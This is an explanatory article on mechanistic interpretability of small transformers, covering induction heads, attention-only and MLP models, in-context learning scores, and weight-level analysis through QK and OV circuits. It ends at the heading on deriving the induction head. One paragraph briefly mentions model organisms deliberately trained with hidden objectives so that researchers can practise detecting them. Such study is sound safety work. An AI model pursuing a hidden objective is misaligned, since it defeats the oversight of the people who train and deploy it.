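# Small Transformers With and Without MLP Layers as Test Models for Induction Heads and Other Circuits

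## Why researchers study very small transformers, and what an induction head is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible continuation. Training adjusts its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes) until those probabilities fit a large body of writing. This produces a working model but doesn't explain how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find that explanation by studying the network's internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, were motivated by safety. People kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in large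 models years after training, and understanding the internals might explain such behaviour or give warning of it. Elhage and colleagues began with models of two layers or fewer, whereas GPT-3, a prominent large model at the time, has 96.

### The parts of a transformer

Before a transformer processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models of Elhage and colleagues). The model holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The residual stream starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

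An ordinary transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information between positions. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the current token and the ones before it, then copies information from the tokens it attends to. An MLP layer (the feed-forward part of the network) applies a non-linear function to each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other positions.

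Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

### The bet on small models

Biologists have learned a great deal about genes and nerve cells from fruit flies and roundworms. They chose these animals because a laboratory can breed them quickly and examine them thoroughly, and they bet that much of what they found would recur in other species. Researchers study small transformers for the same reasons. They can save a two-layer model at hundreds of points during training and remove each of its heads in turn, which would take far more computing resources with a large model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context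 Learning and Induction Heads*, estimate that the compute needed to remove each head once grows as the 1.33rd power of the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much. They compare removing a head to a geneticist knocking out a gene.

Whether small transformers can help explain larger ones depends on universality, the tendency of separately trained networks to develop the same circuits. Olsson and colleagues quote a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and others, which imagines anatomists in a world where no two species had related anatomies. They would have little reason to dissect anything except humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, without universality, interpretability researchers would have to start again with each important model.

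The comparison with biology is imperfect. Flies and humans share ancestors, which gives biologists an independent reason to expect common parts. Two transformers trained separately share only a design, the task of predicting the next token, and perhaps some training text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could justify applying a finding from one model to another, and says the field has no settled answer. He suggests that a mechanism is more likely to recur across models when it operates directly on sequences of tokens and clearly helps predict the next one. His main example is the induction head. Detecting that a phrase has already occurred is useful in nearly any text, whatever the size of the model.

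Small models can also represent only a limited range of features. For example, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses five-layer models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Their neurons specialise in surface grammar, the states of characters and basic storytelling conventions. Models of that size cannot represent features for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies, so researchers cannot find circuits for them there, even with a complete examination.

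For circuits that small models do have, there is some evidence that findings carry over to larger models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) addresses the concern that work on small models and toy tasks might teach nothing general. The researchers started with a circuit that others had found in GPT-2 Small, for a toy task about which of two named people receives something. They used it to make accurate predictions about a different, more complex task in the larger GPT-2 Medium. This is only one step up in size within one family of models, and the researchers acknowledge that GPT-2 Medium is still fairly small.

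AI safety researchers also use "model organism" in another sense, as in the title of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). It means a model deliberately trained to show an unwanted trait, such as a hidden objective, so that others can study the trait or practise detecting it. The small transformers described here have no planted traits. Researchers train them on ordinary text or simple artificial tasks and then examine what has formed inside them.

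### Why the first models had no MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues shrank the transformer and also removed its MLP layers, which they describe as a dramatic simplification. They give two reasons.

One reason to leave out MLP layers is that attention heads can be analysed much more cleanly alone. Heads raised new problems because the main earlier project of this kind had studied an image-recognition network, which had nothing like them. Once researchers know where each head attends, the rest of an attention-only model is linear, apart from a rescaling step that the analysis sets aside. They can then split the model's output into a sum of separate contributions and examine each one. The non-linear function in an MLP layer prevents this split.

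The other reason is that they had tried to understand MLP layers and mostly failed. They struggled even to form hypotheses about what individual neurons did, except for some near the start of the network that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They call this a "major weakness" of the work. In a note added in February 2023, Olah, one of the authors, still ranked it as the paper's biggest weakness.

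Leaving out MLP layers is a large omission. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and Elhage and colleagues point out that their methods apply to less than the remaining third, because many attention heads in such a model interact with MLP layers. A two-layer transformer without MLP layers also differs from a large model in more than size, because it lacks a whole type of layer.

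Elhage and colleagues defend studying attention-only models on the grounds that attention heads in an ordinary transformer also read from and write to the residual stream, and can affect one another directly through it. A circuit made only of heads can therefore exist in a model that has MLP layers, and they report finding such circuits. Olsson and colleagues later trained small models with and without MLP layers, which allows a direct comparison.

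### The induction head

The best-known circuit to come out of this work completes repeated phrases. Olsson and colleagues illustrate it with the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where "The Dursleys" appears several times. The tokenizer splits the phrase into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". Suppose the text contains "The Dursleys had a small son" and later reaches "The Durs". The best guess for the next token is "leys". A model can make that guess without having learned anything about the Dursleys in training, because it can find the earlier "urs" and predict the token that followed it. In general, if B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

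This takes two heads. At the second "urs", the induction head needs to attend to the earlier "leys". A head determines where to attend by comparing what is stored at the current position with what is stored at each earlier one, and at the start the position of "leys" holds nothing about the "urs" before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the position after it, so the position of "leys" then also holds information about "urs". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "urs" matches the current token against this copied information, attends to "leys", and raises the probability of "leys" as the next token. Because the induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, the circuit needs two attention layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models. When the current token has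 not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

Induction heads are named after inductive reasoning. If B followed A last time, B will probably follow A again. The rule works for any A and B, unlike a stored table of common word pairs. It can also give wrong predictions. The same paragraph mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter", and Olsson and colleagues observed that the model became worse at predicting "Potter" during the part of training when induction heads form, because it now predicted "Dursley" again. Many induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one, which can prevent some of these errors. For instance, if the tokenizer cuts "Dursley" and "Dursleys" at the same place, matching only "urs" is not enough to predict the right ending, but also matching "The" or "Mrs" further back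 is.

The induction circuit is unusually small. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists it as having two attention heads, compared with 26 in the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### A definition by behaviour

The 2021 paper identified induction heads by a cluster of things that tended to occur together, some in the weights and some in the attention patterns. The follow-up paper admits that this was vague. It also needed a definition that would work in large models with MLP layers, where reading the weights is much harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head purely by what it does when the input is a sequence of random tokens that repeats. Such a head has two properties:

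- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of the token to which it attends.

If the sequence begins "lamp, seven, whose, granite" and later returns to "lamp", an induction head attends to "seven" and makes "seven" more likely to come next.

Both properties come in degrees, so the researchers score them. For prefix matching, they draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the correct earlier tokens. For copying, they compute which logits the head's output raises and how much of that increase goes to the attended token. There is no natural cutoff for induction heads, but in practice a distinct group scores far above chance. A head must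 pass both tests to count as an induction head. This excludes a few heads that Olsson and colleagues found in their models with more than 16 layers, which match prefixes well but lower the logit of the attended token.

Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a head can find the right token without induction. After "Mrs", a head that attends to any surname in the passage will often land on the correct one without using what followed "Mrs" before. In a random sequence no token is a plausible successor to any other, so only the repetition can help predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues had already tested their account of the mechanism on repeated random sequences, probably the hardest test available, and the heads they had identified passed.

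A behavioural definition is easy to apply to different models. Tom Lieberum applied it to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidate induction heads in both. But the definition only covers what a head does on random tokens, so a head that meets it may do other things on real text and may not use the two-head mechanism found in the small models.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

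Induction heads attracted attention well beyond interpretability because Olsson and colleagues proposed, on evidence they called preliminary and indirect, that they might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's use of its input text, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways, which can give different results.

The more familiar measure is few-shot accuracy. An experimenter puts a few solved examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, adds an unsolved one, and counts how often the model gets it right. Interest in this ability grew sharply with GPT-3.

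Olsson and colleagues chose the other way, which needs no task at all. On ordinary text a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, because it has more context to draw on. Their in-context learning score puts a number on the improvement:

$$\text{score} = \text{loss at the 50th token} - \text{loss at the 500th token}$$

Both losses are averages over many passages. The score is the earlier loss minus the later one, so a larger score means more benefit from context. The 2022 paper reverses the subtraction in places, which makes the same result negative. If the loss falls from 3.0 nats at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th, the score is 0.4, and the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, as a geometric average. The researchers admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token a reader can already tell the language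 and the type of document, and the 500th is close to the end of the 512-token passages they used. They report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

The score covers everything a model gains from context, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but it also can't show which ability produced the gain. Names and phrases recur constantly in ordinary prose, so a model that only repeats them will get a respectable score. Literal repetition helps much less with few-shot translation, where the French word the model has to produce usually appears nowhere in the prompt.

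One of the paper's own results shows how much the score and few-shot accuracy can diverge. After the early part of training, a two-layer model has roughly the same score as one with 13 billion parameters, though nobody would expect the two models to translate equally well from examples. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens, which come before the range the score covers. Showing that induction heads drive the score therefore doesn't prove that they drive few-shot accuracy, and Trott describes their direct role in in-context learning as still under debate in 2025.

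## The small models in use, and which experiments were run on which

Olsson and colleagues compared 34 transformers, including a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model whose in-context learning scores are roughly the same. They measured all 34 during training but removed heads only in the small ones, and they could read an induction head's mechanism from the weights only in models without MLP layers. How well a result is supported therefore depends on which models it comes from.

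### The 34 models

The core of the set is twelve small models. Six have only attention layers and six also have MLP layers, with one of each type at every depth from one to six layers. All twelve have a 768-dimensional residual stream, 12 attention heads per layer, a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a context window of 8,192 tokens. The researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of filtered web pages, internet books and some smaller collections. About a tenth of the data was Python code. They saved a snapshot of the weights every 50 steps, or 200 per model.

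They also trained small models of both types on books alone, to see whether the choice of training text mattered. Another group of models has "smeared keys", a change to the architecture that lets a single attention layer form an induction head. These models have one or two layers, and each has an ordinary model trained in the same way as a control. The last six are "full-scale" models with MLP layers, which Anthropic also used for other projects.

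| Series | Layers | Training text | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | 1 to 6 | Web pages, books, code | 6 |
| Small, with MLP layers | 1 to 6 | Web pages, books, code | 6 |
| Small, attention-only | 1 to 6 | Books | 6 |
| Small, with MLP layers | 1 to 6 | Books | 6 |
| Smeared-key models and controls | 1 and 2 | Web pages, books, code | 4 |
| Full-scale | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24, 40 | Improved version of the mixed text | 6 |
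| **Total** | | | **34** |

The total comes to 34 only if the two controls count as models of their own.

Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, so a difference between, say, the four-layer and five-layer models could come from their random starting weights. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order, so a peculiar stretch of text would have affected all of them at the same point. The models trained on books went through the same changes on different text, which is some evidence that such a stretch did not cause the changes.

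The small models are unusual because, unlike GPT-2, they don't add information about each token's position to the residual stream. Their heads use position only when working out where to attend. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 find their target using position information in the residual stream. The small models cannot form induction heads of this kind, so a complete account of their induction heads may still leave out a kind that larger models use.

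### How the full-scale models differ

The full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, not counting the embedding (the table that turns each token into its starting list of numbers). Their width is 128 numbers times the number of layers, whereas the small models all have the same width. Some heads in the full-scale models are "local" and can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance.

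The full-scale models also have far fewer snapshots. The researchers saved them at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling each time, which gave 15 snapshots of each model, or 14 for the largest. The shortage matters most for the phase change, the short period early in training when induction heads form and the in-context learning score jumps. Olsson and colleagues place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A small model has about 50 snapshots in that window. A full-scale model has a snapshot at 2.15 billion tokens, and in most of the series the next comes at about 4.3 billion. The full-scale snapshots therefore show little more than the values before and after the change, but its shape can be seen in the small models.

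The two series overlap at six layers, where the full-scale model has the same width and number of heads per layer as the small model with MLP layers. Any difference between these two models would have to come from the training text, the local heads, other details of training or chance.

### What MLP layers do to the size of a model

An attention layer has four sets of weights, which produce the queries, keys, values and outputs. Across all 12 heads, each set forms a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers. A standard MLP layer expands the residual stream to four times its width and then shrinks it again, which takes two matrices of 768 by 3,072. Leaving out small terms such as biases, the counts are:

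$$\text{attention, per layer: } 4 \times 768^2 \approx 2.4 \text{ million}$$

$$\text{MLP, per layer: } 2 \times 768 \times 3072 \approx 4.7 \text{ million}$$

$$\text{embedding: } 65{,}536 \times 768 \approx 50.3 \text{ million}$$

By this calculation, a six-layer model with MLPs has 42.5 million parameters excluding the embedding, which agrees with the 42 million that Olsson and colleagues list for the full-scale model of that shape.

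| Layers | Attention-only | With MLP layers | Attention-only, plus embedding | With MLP layers, plus embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | 7.1 million | 52.7 million | 57.4 million |
| 2 | 4.7 million | 14.2 million | 55.0 million | 64.5 million |
| 6 | 14.2 million | 42.5 million | 64.5 million | 92.8 million |

A model with a separate table for turning the residual stream back into token scores has about 50 million more parameters in every case.

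Adding MLP layers at a given depth therefore triples the number of weights in the layers, so the two small series differ in both layer type and model size. If the six-layer model with MLP layers predicts text better, some of the gain may come from its extra 28 million weights. This matters less when the two versions behave alike, because then neither difference seems to have had much effect, unless the two effects cancelled out.

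One can match the sizes instead, either by adding layers to the attention-only model or by widening it. A six-layer attention-only model and a two-layer model with MLP layers both have 14.2 million parameters, not counting the embedding. But their depths differ, and depth matters a great deal for a circuit that needs heads in two successive layers. An attention-only model with a width of about 1,330 would have as many weights in each layer as an attention layer and an MLP layer together at width 768. None of the 34 models is widened this way, and a wider residual stream would be another difference to account for.

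### Which experiments covered which models

The main experiments covered the models as follows.

| Experiment | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curves and in-context learning scores during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring heads for induction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing heads one at a time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working out the mechanism from the weights | Yes | No | No |
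| Examples of more abstract behaviour | No | No | Yes, three heads in the 40-layer model |

The smeared-key models also have loss curves and head scores.

The weight-level work began with a model outside this set, a two-layer attention-only model. For their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues worked out from its weights how one induction head operates. Olsson and colleagues report doing the same for other induction heads since, but they could not yet do it for any model with MLP layers. The examples of abstract behaviour, such as a head that helps with translation, come from a single large model, and nobody had removed that model's heads or worked out from the weights how they operate.

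Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning score. They call it strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium but only correlational in large models. The small models with MLP layers are an important link between the other two groups because they are the only models in the set that have the same types of layer as a large language model and also went through the head-removal experiments.

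### Why nobody removed heads from the larger models

The researchers' reason is the compute required, which they estimate grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. They multiply the compute for one run, which is proportional to $N$, by the number of heads, which they assume grows as $N^{0.33}$.

Even the small models take considerable compute to test. The six-layer ones have 72 heads each. Removing each head separately at each of 200 snapshots, and testing each removal on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, means processing about 74 billion tokens, about seven times as many as the model saw in training.

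The estimate of $N^{1.33}$ also looks too low for these models. The 24-layer full-scale model has about 210 times as many parameters as the 4-layer one. The number of heads per layer rises sixfold, from 8 to 48, as the cube-root rule predicts, but the number of layers also rises sixfold, so the total number of heads rises 36-fold, from 32 to 1,152. On those figures, the compute needed for a full set of removals grows roughly as $N^{1.67}$, and a model a thousand times larger would need about a hundred thousand times the compute.

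The compute required is a good explanation for the lack of head-removal experiments on the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 1,600 heads, but it doesn't explain their absence for the smallest full-scale models. The four-layer full-scale model has only 32 heads and fewer parameters than the four-layer small model with MLP layers, and with 15 snapshots instead of 200, it would have taken less compute to test. Experiments on the two smallest full-scale models would have shown whether head removal gives the same results under a different training set-up, though they would have provided little evidence about models with billions of parameters.

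### Small models that anyone can use

Other researchers have also trained and published small models. The most convenient for comparing types of layer are twelve by Neel Nanda, who worked on both Anthropic papers. At each depth from one to four layers, he trained an attention-only model, a model whose MLP layers use GELU, a non-linear function common in language models, and a model whose MLP layers use SoLU, which Anthropic designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. About a fifth of the training text was Python code, whose regular structure makes it useful for finding simple behaviours.

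The twelve models load through TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda wrote for examining the internals of models like GPT-2. GELU and SoLU models of the same depth are similar enough in size to compare, but comparing either with an attention-only model brings back the size mismatch described above. At a width of 512, which the models' names indicate, an attention layer has about 1 million weights and an MLP layer adds about 2.1 million.

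Nanda's *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*, the four-layer GELU model, comes with its initial weights and a folder of checkpoints, so researchers can follow its development. The finished model takes up 254 megabytes, or roughly 60 million numbers at four bytes each. About 12.6 million of those belong to its attention and MLP layers, and nearly all the rest convert tokens into the residual stream and back. The documentation is less thorough, and the page for Nanda's *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, the two-layer attention-only model, has no description. The models also stop at four layers, so researchers can't use them to test whether a pattern continues at five or six.

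Older tutorials load these models with HookedTransformer, a part of the TransformerLens library that its developers have marked for removal in the next major version. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, existing code will keep working throughout version 3, but new projects should use the replacement, TransformerBridge.

### The 3-million-parameter model

Studies of how circuits develop during training often use a smaller model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. The one in *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Earlier studies had identified two of the model's 16 heads as previous-token heads and two as induction heads, so researchers can check new methods against these findings. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via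 the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) follows individual heads in models of this kind through five stages of training.

There are also four versions of the model, trained from different starting weights and with the text in a different order. Researchers can use them to check whether a result recurs when only these random choices change, which addresses one weakness of Olsson and colleagues' set.

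The two-layer model with eight heads per layer is small mainly because its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens. A configuration file from jqhoogland (2024), *H2-dh32 / model.yaml*, describes a closely related model with two heads per layer and a width of 256. If the eight-head model has the same width, its attention layers hold about half a million weights and its token tables another 2.6 million, which fits the stated total of 3 million. A similar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also has two layers and eight heads per layer, with a width of 256, but its vocabulary has 50,259 tokens. Its attention layers are therefore the same size, but the whole model has about 26 million parameters, so the total parameter count can be a poor guide to how much of a model's mechanism there is to explain.

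The small vocabulary also has a disadvantage, which is that it splits many words into fragments ("wavelength" becomes "wa", "vel" and "ength") and often leaves spaces as separate tokens. Wang and colleagues found that predicting spaces was an important part of what their model learned, and they attribute this partly to the tokenizer. Someone who finds a new structure in this model should check that it also appears in a model with a larger vocabulary.

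The two configuration files specify the same kind of position handling as Anthropic's small models, with no position information in the residual stream. Induction heads appear in small models from both Anthropic and Timaeus, but these models are not fully independent tests of universality because they share this design choice.

### Smaller, simpler and larger alternatives

Researchers build even smaller models for some experiments that need hundreds of training runs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses three-layer attention-only models with one head per layer and a width of 256. Each head combines its query and key weights in a single matrix, and the weights that determine what it writes stay fixed. That leaves three 256-by-256 matrices to train, or about 200,000 numbers, and a run takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

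The researchers chose a width that gave the model exactly enough room for three competing versions of an induction circuit, and a task that only some form of induction could solve. The model is well suited to studying how the starting weights affect which version dominates. It can't show how induction develops alongside the other things a language model learns, because its training data contain nothing else to learn.

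TinyStories models are useful when a researcher wants a small model that has ordinary MLP layers and writes readable English. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li introduced the story collection in 2023. Its vocabulary and plots are simple, so a small model has less to learn than it would from web text, and researchers can examine such a model thoroughly. However, these models have a narrow range of features, as already seen in the five-layer models of *Sparse Transformer*.

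Pythia is a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. Its main models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout their training. This makes Pythia well suited to testing whether something found in a toy model also happens in larger ones. All its models have MLP layers, so researchers still need separate attention-only models to study what those layers change.

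## Reading an attention-only model from its weights

Elhage and colleagues explained what attention heads do by multiplying a model's weight matrices until each product related tokens directly to other tokens. They started with a model with no layers, then added one attention layer, then a second. Their models typically had 12 heads per layer, each 64 numbers wide, and a residual stream of 768 numbers.

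### A model with no layers

A zero-layer model has only an embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns that vector into logits. Let $t_i$ stand for the token at position $i$, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Then

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a column for every current token and a row for every possible next token. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so it does best when the table matches bigram statistics, which measure how likely each token is to follow the current one. For example, "Obama" should have a high value in the "Barack" column.

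The match can only be approximate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, but the two matrices that produce it hold only about 77 million numbers.

Every larger model contains a table of this kind, because the residual stream also carries each token's embedding directly to the unembedding. The table mostly supplies bigram statistics that the rest of the model doesn't cover.

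### Adding one attention layer

At position $i$, a head $h$ gives each position $j \le i$ a share of its attention, $A^h_{ij}$. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a value matrix $W_V$, adds the results, weighted by these shares, and multiplies the total by an output matrix $W_O$. Since the two matrices always act together, their product, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, can replace them.

Most software joins the results of all the heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same output as a sum of separate contributions. A one-layer model therefore computes

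$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j\Big)$$

and multiplying out the bracket gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor for each stage of the model into a sum with one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which is the same bigram table as in the zero-layer model. Each head adds a term, so a single layer with 12 heads gives 13 terms.

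The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this operation into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a scaling factor that varies with the input. This factor doesn't change which tokens a path connects, but it makes the importance of paths through different layers hard to compare.

### The QK and OV circuits

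A head sets its attention by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each available position. The query and key matrices also act only as a pair, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, so in a one-layer model

$$A^h_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(t_i^\top\, W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E\, t_j\big)$$

The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.

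Each head now has two token-by-token tables. The QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, contains a score for every pairing of a current token with an earlier one and determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, contains the effect of every attended token on the logit of every possible next token. The order of the matrices varies between sources. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), for instance, writes $W_V W_O$ because it treats token vectors as rows. It also explicitly divides each score by the square root of the head's width, a factor that the formula above absorbs into the weights.

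The softmax is the only non-linear step left. One can separate it from the rest by running the model on a text, recording each head's attention pattern, and running the model again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Each attended token contributes its column of the OV table, multiplied by a fixed share of attention, and the contributions add up. This justifies studying the two circuits separately, although the fixed patterns apply only to that text.

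These formulas also leave out position, which affects only the queries and keys in these models. A few heads in the one-layer models rely heavily on position, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

### Skip-trigrams

Together, a head's two tables show patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In each pattern, an earlier token and the current token make some next token more likely. For instance, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head makes "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", more likely.

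Most of the heads spend much of their capacity on copying. Their OV circuits raise the logit of whichever token they attend to, and their QK circuits attend to tokens that could plausibly come next. One such pattern handles words that the tokenizer splits inconsistently. The tokenizer may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", the head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

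The tables also exposed a kind of mistake. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit connects "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit receives no information about the current token, so "keep" has to favour the two endings in the same proportion after "in" as after "at". With invented numbers, where full attention to "keep" would add 5 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay":

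| Current token | Attention on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| at | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. After "at", it even raises "mind" more than "bay". The direct path can correct some of this by making "mind" less likely after "at" through its bigram table, but it does so whether or not "keep" appeared earlier.

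Two heads could avoid the error if one handled "in" and the other "at". According to *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, this solution fails when more skip-trigrams share a source token than the model has heads, and the model may then spread them across combinations of heads. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like "keep in bay" in their models' weights, but did not measure how much these errors add to the loss.

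### Why one-layer models are more than skip-trigrams

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) described a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. Buck Shlegeris objected in a 2023 post that such a model can do more. Each token's effect depends on the other tokens in the text, because they all share a fixed total of attention.

His example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the last letter when the current token is Q. Knowing only one of the first two letters doesn't help, because T and F remain equally likely. Adding separate contributions from the two letters doesn't work either. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts that A, B, C and D add to T's score relative to F's. The correct answers require $a+c$ and $b+d$ to be positive and $a+d$ and $b+c$ to be negative. But each pair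 of sums adds up to $a+b+c+d$, which can't be both positive and negative. Q makes the same contribution every time, so including it doesn't remove the contradiction.

One attention layer with two heads can solve the task. If B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing as a result. If B is absent, it attends to C or D instead, raising T for C and F for D. The second head works the same way with A in place of B, except that it raises F for C and T for D. C's entries in the first head's tables are the same in every string, but C affects that head's output only when B is absent.

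Path expansion is still valid despite this objection, because the equation for a one-layer model already includes the softmax. Elhage and colleagues also mention in a footnote that attention depends on all the available tokens. But the table entries can't be read as independent rules. One can still treat skip-trigrams as basic units that compete for attention, but predicting which ones will take effect then requires knowing which tokens tend to occur together. Shlegeris concluded that interpretability researchers should expect to need the data as well as the weights.

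Adhikari (2025) builds on his post with a trained model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. Each sequence contains two different names followed by a repeat of one, and the model must give the name that was not repeated. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half. With two heads, it was always right. One head mostly raised the scores of both names, while the other mostly raised the correct name's score and lowered the incorrect one's.

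Skip-trigrams that use position can solve the task by raising the logits of the names in the first two places and slightly lowering the logit of the name in the third. Adhikari describes the task as beyond skip-trigrams, which is true only of those that ignore position. The trained model does show competition for attention. On average, its second head attended more to whichever of the first two names was not repeated. In a single layer, the attention scores of those names cannot depend on the third name, so the shift must come from the third name taking attention away from them.

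### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

Nobody can inspect billions of table entries by eye, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether a head copies. They used eigenvalues. If a matrix $M$ multiplies some vector $v$ and returns the same vector scaled by a number $\lambda$, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, then $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $M$. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted group of tokens that raises its own logits. Adhikari gives the summary score as

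$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 when all are negative. Random matrices tend to score near 0, because their positive and negative eigenvalues roughly cancel. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of the one-layer models were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables.

A high score is strong evidence of copying, but it does not prove that every token raises its own logit. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

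$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score. Yet the first token, whose effects are in the first column, lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. The researchers also looked at the diagonal entries and at how often a token raised its own probability more than any other token's. These measures mostly agreed.

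The test takes little compute because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. One can reorder the product and compute them from a 64-by-64 matrix instead of a 50,000-by-50,000 one.

### Two layers and three kinds of composition

With a second attention layer, a head can read what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. If no second-layer head did this, a two-layer model would simply be a one-layer model with more heads. There are three ways for a later head to use an earlier head's output:

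- **Q-composition.** The later head computes its queries from that output, which changes what the current position looks for.
- **K-composition.** It computes its keys from that output, which changes what an earlier position can be found by.
- **V-composition.** It computes its values from that output, which changes what information it moves once it attends.

V-composition appears when one expands the logits. Two layers with 12 heads each give $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms, with one for the direct path, 24 for single heads and 144 for pairs of heads. Each pair acts as what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, with its own attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and its own OV matrix $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$. For instance, two previous-token heads in successive layers together move information forward two positions.

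Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern, so they don't appear as separate terms in the logits. Finding them requires expanding the attention scores of a second-layer head. The query has 13 possible sources, the current token's embedding and the 12 first-layer heads. The key also has 13, which again gives 169 terms.

### Deriving the induction head

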